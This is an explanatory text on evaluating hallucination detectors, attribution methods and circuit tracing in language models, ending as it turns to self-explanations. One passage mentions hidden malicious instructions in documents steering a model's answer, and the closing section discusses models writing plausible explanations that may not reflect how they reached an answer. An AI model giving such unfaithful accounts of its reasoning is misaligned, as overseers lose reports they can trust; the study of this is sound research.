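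If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", then P is 1/6 and R is 1. The result is 0.29, so the rule labels a correct answer as hallucinated. If the reference is "December 15, 2022" and the answer is "December 15, 2021", then P and R are both 2/3. The result is 0.67, so the rule labels a wrong answer as correct.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had three people check 200 answers that Mistral-7B wrote to questions from Google searches. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinated were wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini labelled as hallucinated. Each method identified 96% of the wrong answers. The researchers deliberately included many answers that the two methods labelled differently, so labelling mistakes would probably be less common among ordinary answers.

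Changing the labels can change which detector seems best. On the full set of these questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels, slightly ahead of semantic entropy at 0.836. With GPT-4o-mini's labels, perplexity fell to 0.584 and semantic entropy to 0.729. Janiak and colleagues describe perplexity's fall as 45.9%, but they divide by the lower figure, and the fall is 31% of the original 0.852. The effect also depends on which model answers the questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose only from 0.751 to 0.760.

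Part of the problem is that ROUGE-L penalises extra words, so long answers tend to be labelled "hallucinated", and a detector that responds to length will match those labels. Janiak and colleagues found that simple statistics of answer length often matched or beat more complex detectors. Showing the model five examples of short answers reduced the disagreement between the two kinds of label, probably because the model's own answers then looked more like the references.

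Labels that share a detector's bias can make it look better than it is, but random labelling mistakes make a good detector look worse. Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 0.90, and a tenth of the answers under each label belong under the other. If these mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, the measured AUROC will be 0.82.

### Labels from LLM judges

LLM judges recognise that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but their labels depend on the criterion in the prompt. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares labels based on whether the reference supports the answer with labels based on whether the answer is factually correct. For a question about the capital of Australia with the reference "Canberra", the two criteria disagree in one of four cases.

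| Answer | Supported by the reference? | Factually correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra, founded in 1913 | No | Yes |
| Canberra, founded in 1850 | No | No |
| Sydney | No | No |

For general questions, judging by support penalises answers that add correct details, since the reference is often only a word or two.

Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers by factual correctness and a second person label 300 of them independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

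κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters each call half of the answers wrong, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8. The two human raters reached a kappa of 0.81. Overall, word-overlap measures, an entailment model and seven LLM judges agreed much less with the human labels. Telling a judge to look for factual errors instead of unsupported content improved agreement for most combinations of judge and answering model, mainly by reducing false alarms. Using a more capable judge did not reliably remove the bias.

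OpenAI used an LLM judge with web access to measure factual errors in its own models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), people who independently checked the same claims agreed with the judge on 75% of them. In the cases where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, since checking a claim takes patience and a good search, but OpenAI gives no figures. The 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims were false. Two raters who each called a random 10% of claims false would agree on about 82% of them.

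The labels can also depend on how refusals are treated. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination, while Li and colleagues remove such answers. If a model gives 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 refusals, the base rate of hallucination is 40% under the first rule and 25% under the second.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Even with perfect labels, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that most flags will be correct. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It therefore flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only about 30% of its flags are correct.

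This is a good detector by current standards, slightly better than the best probe by Obeso and colleagues on long factual answers. If the detector's scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.93. The share of flags that are right, called precision, depends on the base rate:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here r is the share of wrong answers the detector catches, f is the share of right answers it wrongly flags, and b is the base rate. With r = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the results are:

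| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Many benchmarks, like the first row, contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A team that chose a detector on such a benchmark might expect nine in ten flags to be correct, then find in use that seven in ten are wrong. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites Bar-Hillel's 1980 work on the underlying mistake, the base-rate fallacy.

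AUROC hides the problem because it depends only on r and f at each possible threshold, and neither includes b. Researchers like it for the same reason. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for errors in tool use, uses AUROC to compare models that make errors at different rates. AUROC suits that purpose, but it doesn't measure how much time people will spend checking correct answers.

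The area under the precision-recall curve reflects the base rate, but it looks high when errors are common, as in the SelfCheckGPT test. In a test of models that answer questions about medical images, *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) reports an area of 0.73 for one detector. Guessing would score about 0.77, because 76.5% of the answers were hallucinated, and the detector's AUROC was only 0.37. When errors are rare, a low area can still be far better than guessing. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports an area of 0.36 for finding the first token of each hallucination, which is 15 times what guessing would score, because only 2.4% of tokens were first tokens of a hallucination.

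Neither area shows how many false alarms a user will face. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) makes this point about software that looks for early cancer. To show the number of false alarms, researchers need to report r and f at a threshold they chose before the test, along with the base rate. Readers can then use the formula to estimate precision for their own base rate.

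Readers also need to know whether a detector's error rate is measured per claim or per answer. If a claim checker wrongly flags 10% of correct claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 88% of answers that contain 20 claims, all of them correct.

The formula assumes that r and f stay the same in the new setting, but they may change. For example, a detector based on sampling may catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors, because more of those errors repeat across samples. The safest check is to label a random sample of answers from the intended use. Where errors are rare, this takes a lot of labelling. A sample of 1,000 answers with a 5% base rate contains only about 50 errors, and if the detector catches 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 67% to 89%.

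## Explaining an output by the parts of the input that drove it

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The parts may be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. These scores help explain what led the model to write an answer, which a detector that flags the answer doesn't show. Some methods change the input and measure the effect, while others calculate scores from the model's internal numbers.

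### Removing one word at a time

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". The most direct way to find out which words mattered is to remove or mask one, run the model again, and see how far the probability of "barking" falls:

score of word i = P(barking | full prompt) − P(barking | prompt without word i)

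Repeating this for each word gives the attribution. In the table, which uses invented figures, the model assigns "barking" a probability of 0.30 and "walking" 0.20 when given the full prompt.

| Word removed | P(barking) | Score for "barking" | P(walking) | Score for "barking" instead of "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| dog | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| stop | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
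| Can | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

"From" scores highest for "barking" because a verb that follows it must end in "-ing", but "walking" would fit just as well. The last column subtracts the fall in the probability of "walking", so it shows what favoured "barking" over "walking". In that column "stop" scores highest, since people usually want to stop something annoying. Yin and Neubig checked both kinds of score on sentences where grammar determines which word matters. For example, "teenagers" is why "Many teenagers were helping" continues with "themselves" and not "herself". The contrastive scores identified such words better, while the ordinary ones did not always beat random scores.

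### Gradients and attention weights

Measuring each word's effect by removing it requires one run of the model per word. A gradient measures how quickly the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the words. This is much faster, but it requires white-box access and describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a model already assigns its answer a probability close to 1, its output may barely respond to a small change in the word that made the probability so high.

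Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank baseline, b, to the real input, x:

A(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × average of ∂f/∂x(i) along the path

In theory, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference in output between the baseline and the real input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) found that this fails in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. With 200 steps along the path, the median discrepancy was 47% of the difference in output. It fell to 17% when Nguyen kept the choice of sub-networks fixed along the path. The scores were still useful for ranking, and beat random rankings on 91% of the tokens in a deletion test.

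Attention weights are convenient because the model already computes them, but researchers disagree about whether they explain its outputs. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that they often had no correlation with gradient scores, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that the alternative weights did badly in one of its tests. These tests used recurrent networks, an older design. In current models, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) found that average attention identified influential sentences fairly well in Llama-3-8B but poorly in Phi-3-mini, so it needs to be checked on each model.

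### LIME and Shapley values

Removing one word at a time can mislead when one word's effect depends on another, as in "not bad". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which removes random sets of words instead. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The formula is limited to a few words so that people can read it, and the weight it gives each word is that word's attribution.

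Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. LIME revealed a flaw that was not apparent from the classifier's 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The value of feature i is its average effect when added to every possible set of the other features:

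φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over all sets that leave out i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. Suppose a model rates a review's chance of being positive at 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.7 for "not bad". With two features, both weights in the formula are 1/2:

φ(not) = ½(0.4 − 0.5) + ½(0.7 − 0.1) = 0.25

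φ(bad) = ½(0.1 − 0.5) + ½(0.7 − 0.4) = −0.05

The values add up to 0.20, the difference between 0.7 and 0.5. Removing one word at a time would instead give "not" 0.6 and "bad" 0.3. The value for "bad" is positive because adding it to "not" makes the review more positive, but its average effect over both orders of adding the words is not positive.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three desirable properties, including that the scores add up to the output and that a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Shapley values take a lot of computation, since 20 words have more than a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, usually assuming that features are independent. Computation remains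 a limitation in recent work on financial text, such as *Shapley in Context* (2026).

Scores that add up don't necessarily answer a practical question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for sufficiently flexible models, Integrated Gradients and SHAP can do no better than guessing at how the output responds to a change in a feature. A feature with a score of zero may still affect the output. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean the scores are usually wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing it by running the model many times.

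### Choosing which output to explain

A classifier has one output to explain, but a language model has one for every token it writes, and earlier tokens influence later ones. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict that an adjective such as "noir" comes next, while "black" determines which adjective. An attribution for "noir" can therefore point to the model's own earlier words or to the prompt, depending on which of them the method scores.

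On 120 short questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question only 25%. The rest went to formatting tokens and standing instructions. When Nguyen scored only the prompt, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. Even explaining the logarithm of a token's probability instead of the probability reordered the prompt tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.47 between the two orderings.

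When someone traces a hallucination in a summary, the source document may have contributed even if most of the attribution falls on the summary's preceding words. To test that, one has to keep those words fixed and score only the document. To explain a whole answer, one can add the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities and measure how the total changes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead traces influence through the generated text. Its method beat ordinary attribution in all 40 comparisons on deletion tests, by 11% on average.

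A word's effect on the output can also depend on other words. Sun describes a fact-checking example in which "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. This match supports the verdict, but separate scores for each occurrence don't show that. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, though its examples are statistical models simpler than language models.

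### Retrieved passages and training examples

Scoring sentences is often more practical than scoring words when the input is long. ContextCite, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes random sets of sentences and records how the probability of the original statement changes. Like LIME, it then fits a linear formula, with most weights set to zero because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example with 98 sentences, ContextCite needed only 32 runs, while removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98. In tests on two models and three tasks, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients and removing one sentence at a time.

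ContextCite looks for the input sentences that caused a model to make a statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misreads a sentence, a search for support may find nothing, while ContextCite can identify that sentence. It can also find malicious instructions hidden in a document. When such an instruction had changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked it the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

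Removing text works less well for telling whether a fact came from the passages or the model's memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) instead changed a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, the claim was counted as coming from memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims were counted this way, depending on the model, and the share rose when the false date was further from the true one.

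Abbas and colleagues then tested whether attribution could identify these claims without altering the passages. Removing one passage at a time gave AUROCs of only 0.54–0.67, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it on. Removing a passage the model used changes little if another passage or the model's memory can supply the same fact. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed token with and without the passages gave an average AUROC of 0.79, but this mostly detected whether the model already knew the fact rather than whether it used the passages. Of 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages, 191 still followed the altered passages.

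Attribution methods can also trace an output to training examples. Retraining the model without one example would be equivalent to deleting a passage from the input, but doing this repeatedly for a large language model takes far too much computation. Researchers therefore estimate the effect, for instance with linear formulas like ContextCite's or with Shapley values, which *TokenShapley* (2025) describes as widely used for this purpose. Such estimates require the training data, which users of commercial models rarely have.

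### Testing an attribution by deleting text

If an attribution is faithful, removing the words it ranks highest should make the answer much less probable, and keeping only those words should preserve most of its probability. Two standard measures express this:

comprehensiveness = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without the top words)

sufficiency = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | top words only)

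If the three probabilities are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.85, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. A better explanation has higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency. The benchmark *ERASER* (2019) helped make these measures standard and supplied passages that people had highlighted as reasons for the right answer.

The weakness of both tests is that text with many words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data. The answer's probability may fall because the missing words mattered, or because the model handles broken text badly. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) illustrate this with a classifier trained on single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which was not in the classifier's training data. The classifier's output for that token, and any score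 based on that output, therefore depend largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights.

Their remedy is to include texts with missing words in training, which reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and requires such training for faithfulness. But most users can't retrain the model they want to explain, and an explanation of a retrained model may not hold for the original. Language models also have the opposite problem of being able to fill in deleted content from memory, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes.

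### Comparing attributions with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare an attribution with random selections of tokens, which the standard tests don't do. They keep the 20% of tokens that the attribution ranks highest, alter the rest, and measure how much of the model's original prediction remains. They repeat this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The attribution's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats, so an uninformative attribution would score about 50%.

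Two operators alter the tokens outside the set being tested. One deletes them, and the other replaces them with tokens from other examples, which keeps the text at its original length. In one example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the attribution highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". The highlighted words beat 92% of the random sets when the other words are deleted, but only 68% when they are replaced.

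Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks, for 56 combinations. With deletion, 18 combinations had a win rate below 50%, meaning random tokens preserved the prediction better than the highlighted ones. Fourteen of these used gradient scores. Most of the 18 were only slightly or moderately below 50%, and a figure such as 49.6% is indistinguishable from chance, but users would still have done about as well with random highlights.

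The choice of operator could reverse the verdict, as these win rates for attention scores show.

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Results that agree across operators, as in the last row, are stronger evidence of faithfulness than a high score from one. Replacement is also an imperfect standard, since the new tokens may contain hints of their own.

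Agreement with human highlights did not predict faithfulness. On one dataset and three models, the correlation between win rates and overlap with human highlights was below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, the test could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14, but a strong relationship is unlikely, at least on this task.

### What an attribution can establish about one answer

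Suppose deleting one sentence from a document lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.2, deleting random sentences of similar length barely changes it, and replacing the sentence has the same effect as deleting it. We can then fairly say that this model, given this prompt, would have been much less likely to produce this answer without that sentence. This doesn't show how the model used the sentence, or that it would rely on similar sentences elsewhere. We could conclude even less from a small effect, since another passage may contain the same fact.

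Knowing which parts of the input drove an answer does not show that the answer is true. The influential sentence may be false, like the one that dates Google's founding to 2001, or the model may have misread it. Basu and Chakraborty point out that an attribution can also be faithful to a model that relies on a misleading pattern, as the classifier of religious posts did.

Attribution can still help people look for errors by showing them what to check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest and asked whether its earlier answer was correct. The model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones substantially better than it did with the whole context. Attribution only selects the evidence here, and a separate check tests whether it supports the answer.

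## Explaining an output by the model's internal computation

Feature attribution can show that a name in a question strongly influenced the answer, but not how the model processed the name. To find out, researchers break the model's activations into parts that people can understand and trace how those parts affect one another. Hallucination about named people is one of the cases they have studied most closely.

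### Breaking activations into features

A single number in a model's activations rarely corresponds to one concept. It may be high for several unrelated topics, probably because models represent more concepts than they have numbers. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to correspond to one concept, such as basketball or an apology.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds such features. It approximates a list of activations, x, as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

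x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a feature's direction, each a is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty for every active feature. Suppose x is (3.0, 1.2), b is zero, and two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have strengths 2 and 1.5. They add up to (2.9, 1.2), so the squared error is 0.01. If the penalty is 0.1 per feature, a third feature that removed this error would raise the total, because it would add 0.1 and subtract only 0.01. Researchers then label each feature, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

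### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a Llama model. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other.

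The best features worked for all four kinds of name. In the smaller Gemma model, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". These features were clearest in the middle layers.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations:

x(new) = x + αd

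Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma chat model refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. Random features served as a comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

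The features act partly through attention. Some attention heads fetch facts associated with a name, and they attend less to the name when the unknown-name feature is strong. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, which had no chat training, so chat training probably reused an existing mechanism to produce refusals.

### From features to an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model computes the next ones. A transcoder instead uses sparse features to predict the output of a layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) from its input. The MLP is the part of the layer that transforms each token's activations separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer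 and all later ones.

Substituting these features for every MLP gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention weights and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce its activations. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible next tokens. The strength of the arrow from a source s to a target t is

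A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight that connects the two. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Even a short prompt can give millions of arrows, so software removes those with little influence on the output. Researchers then group related features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating California features instead changed its answer to "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step, Texas, that appears in neither the prompt nor the output.

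### How a familiar name leads to a false answer

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised instead of answering. In the graph, the apology traced back to a group of "can't answer" features. These features received positive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so declining appeared to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names added to this input.

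When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". The table illustrates the arithmetic with invented figures. If the "can't answer" features need a total input of at least 2 to become active, only the question about Batkin activates them.

| Input to the "can't answer" features | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan | Andrej Karpathy |
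|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with an assistant | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Unfamiliar name | +3 | 0 | +1 |
| Known answer | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| Total | 7 | −2 | 1 |

The last column shows a real error. The model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They responded to Karpathy's familiar name, but the model apparently could not recall any of his papers. With the default refusal suppressed, it produced a plausible title from his field. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

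Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them strongly enough in the Karpathy prompt produced a refusal. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal. The researchers generally had to push features far beyond their normal strengths to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

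### Other models and other errors

At least one model seems to attempt an answer by default rather than refuse. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly and refused 147. All the refusals concerned events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. The model never refused an obscure older question, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei found features for refusal but none specific to confabulation, which suggests that refusal in this model needs a trigger, such as a recent date.

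Kazei also tested whether steering could turn false answers into refusals. Steering made Qwen begin every reply like a refusal, often with "As", but only about a third of these replies ended as refusals. Forcing the opening word without changing the activations worked equally well. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the openings became refusals under very strong steering, but only 30–40% did under weaker steering. Steering in the opposite direction turned most of Qwen's refusals into false answers but left its correct answers intact. The steering direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins rather than whether the model has the fact, which limits its use for preventing hallucinations.

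The known-name circuit also does not explain errors about two familiar people. In Tong and colleagues' example of Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, the model chose the wrong musician although it had the relevant facts. Tong and colleagues distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by the prompt and unstable inference. Suppressing the default refusal could contribute to any of these errors, but it most directly explains why a model answers when it lacks the knowledge.

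### Describing activations in ordinary language

Labelling features by hand is slow, so some researchers train language models to describe activations directly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that a natural language autoencoder has two parts. One writes an English description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate.

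*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a text description can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it accurately without explaining the model's output. For example, a description that mentions Karpathy and neural networks might help reconstruct an activation without revealing that the familiar name suppressed a refusal. To test whether the name had that effect, researchers would still have to change the activation.

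An activation oracle is a copy of the model with extra training to answer questions about activations, such as whether they represent a particular topic. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles can miss specific concepts that the activations represent, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared activation oracles with natural language autoencoders on the same activations and found that their descriptions shared only a minority of concepts. The oracle received one generic request instead of specific questions, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but fluent descriptions still need independent checks.

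### How much of the computation a graph captures

Ameisen and colleagues first ran their replacement model without corrections. On an 18-layer research model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts. They excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so the rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used different prompts, so the figures are not comparable.

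With the corrections, the replacement model matches the original exactly on the prompt being studied, but this is true by construction and doesn't show that the two use the same mechanism. Two scores measure how much the graph relies on corrections, which nobody can interpret. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features or tokens instead of corrections. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through a correction. If features and tokens supply 80% of the input at each of three steps, completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

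*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on two small models. However, high completeness can be misleading. When *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a model but kept the old transcoder, the replacement score on prompts about that fact fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only 0.06, apparently because the corrections absorbed what the features could no longer represent.

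Some features may also depend on how the transcoder was trained. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 transcoders for open models. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron (one unit of the original MLP) often accounted for about half of all feature activity. Other features varied more between training runs. Only 9,800 of one transcoder's roughly 32,000 features had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of those matched single neurons.

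A replacement model built from the most active neurons, with a small trained correction, reproduced the original model's outputs better than transcoders did. But transcoders were much better at representing specific concepts. Their features responded to the intended two-word phrase in 76% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. Researchers may have to choose between units that are easy to label and units that reproduce the model's behavior more closely.

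Graphs also omit parts of the computation. They don't show why attention heads attend to particular tokens. When Claude correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed information coming from option B but not how the model identified it as correct. Graphs also normally show only active features. The key fact about the Karpathy error, however, is that the "can't answer" features were not active enough. Researchers found that mechanism by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

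### How labels can mislead

Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for arithmetic features by testing every pair of two-digit numbers. They had labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The texts they had used for labelling did not show the difference. Labels such as "known answer" are harder to check because nobody can list every question the model can answer.

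A label can also make many narrow features look like one general feature. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They often combine such narrow features into one box on a graph, which makes the graph readable but adds another judgement that could be wrong.

### What an intervention proves

If suppressing a group of features changes the original model's answer, those features can influence that answer at the strength tested. This is stronger evidence than a graph alone, but it doesn't show that the features' label is correct or that the model normally reaches its answer through them. Kazei found three directions, 50 to 81 degrees apart, that could each turn most of Qwen's false answers into the openings of refusals. A direction that has this effect therefore isn't necessarily the one the model itself uses to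 refuse.

Large interventions are also open to doubt because they may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, added directions about twice as long as the activations. Comparing the results with those of adding random directions of the same length helps, but doesn't rule out this possibility.

An intervention can also appear to confirm a graph when the method guarantees that the two agree. Ameisen and colleagues held activations fixed up to a chosen layer during interventions, so direct effects before that layer had to match the graph. Effects on the final output are a better test. Across pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

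### What an explanation costs and who can produce one

Most of the computation goes into training the transcoder, which can then be reused for many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. CLT-Forge trained a transcoder for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 processor-hours.

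A person must also interpret each graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained reader can usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours, and needs more time for interventions. That much time may be reasonable for investigating a serious or recurring error, but not for checking every answer.

The method requires access to the model's weights and activations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for models with public weights, and Neuronpedia hosts a website for exploring the graphs. The library also needs transcoders already trained for the model. For a closed model, only the developer or someone with its permission can produce such an explanation. A graph of an open model given the same text would explain only the open model's computation.

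## Explanations and reasoning that the model writes itself

Most users cannot produce attribution graphs, but anyone can ask a chatbot to explain its answer. An explanation written by the model that gave the answer is called a self-explanation. Self-explanations are fluent and usually plausible. To test whether they are also faithful, researchers add something to the prompt that is known to affect the answer, alter the model's reasoning, or check whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

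### Before or after the answer

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) sorts the available tests by whether the model writes its explanation before or after its answer. Suppose a model reads a patient's record, answers "high risk", and is then asked why. The explanation can't have caused the answer, because the model wrote the answer first. It may still be faithful, because attention gives the model access to the activations it computed while reading the record. But nothing ensures that the explanation reflects what those activations did, and the model may instead write the reasons that doctors usually give for such a verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model generates explanations by the same process as answers, without information about how it reached the answer.

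A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so those tokens are part of the input when it computes the answer. In a long multiplication, the model may need the intermediate results it wrote. On an easier question, it may strongly favour one answer before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning may merely lead to that answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking for reasoning can also change the answer.

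Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought, often follow that reasoning with a final answer and a short justification.

### Planting a hint

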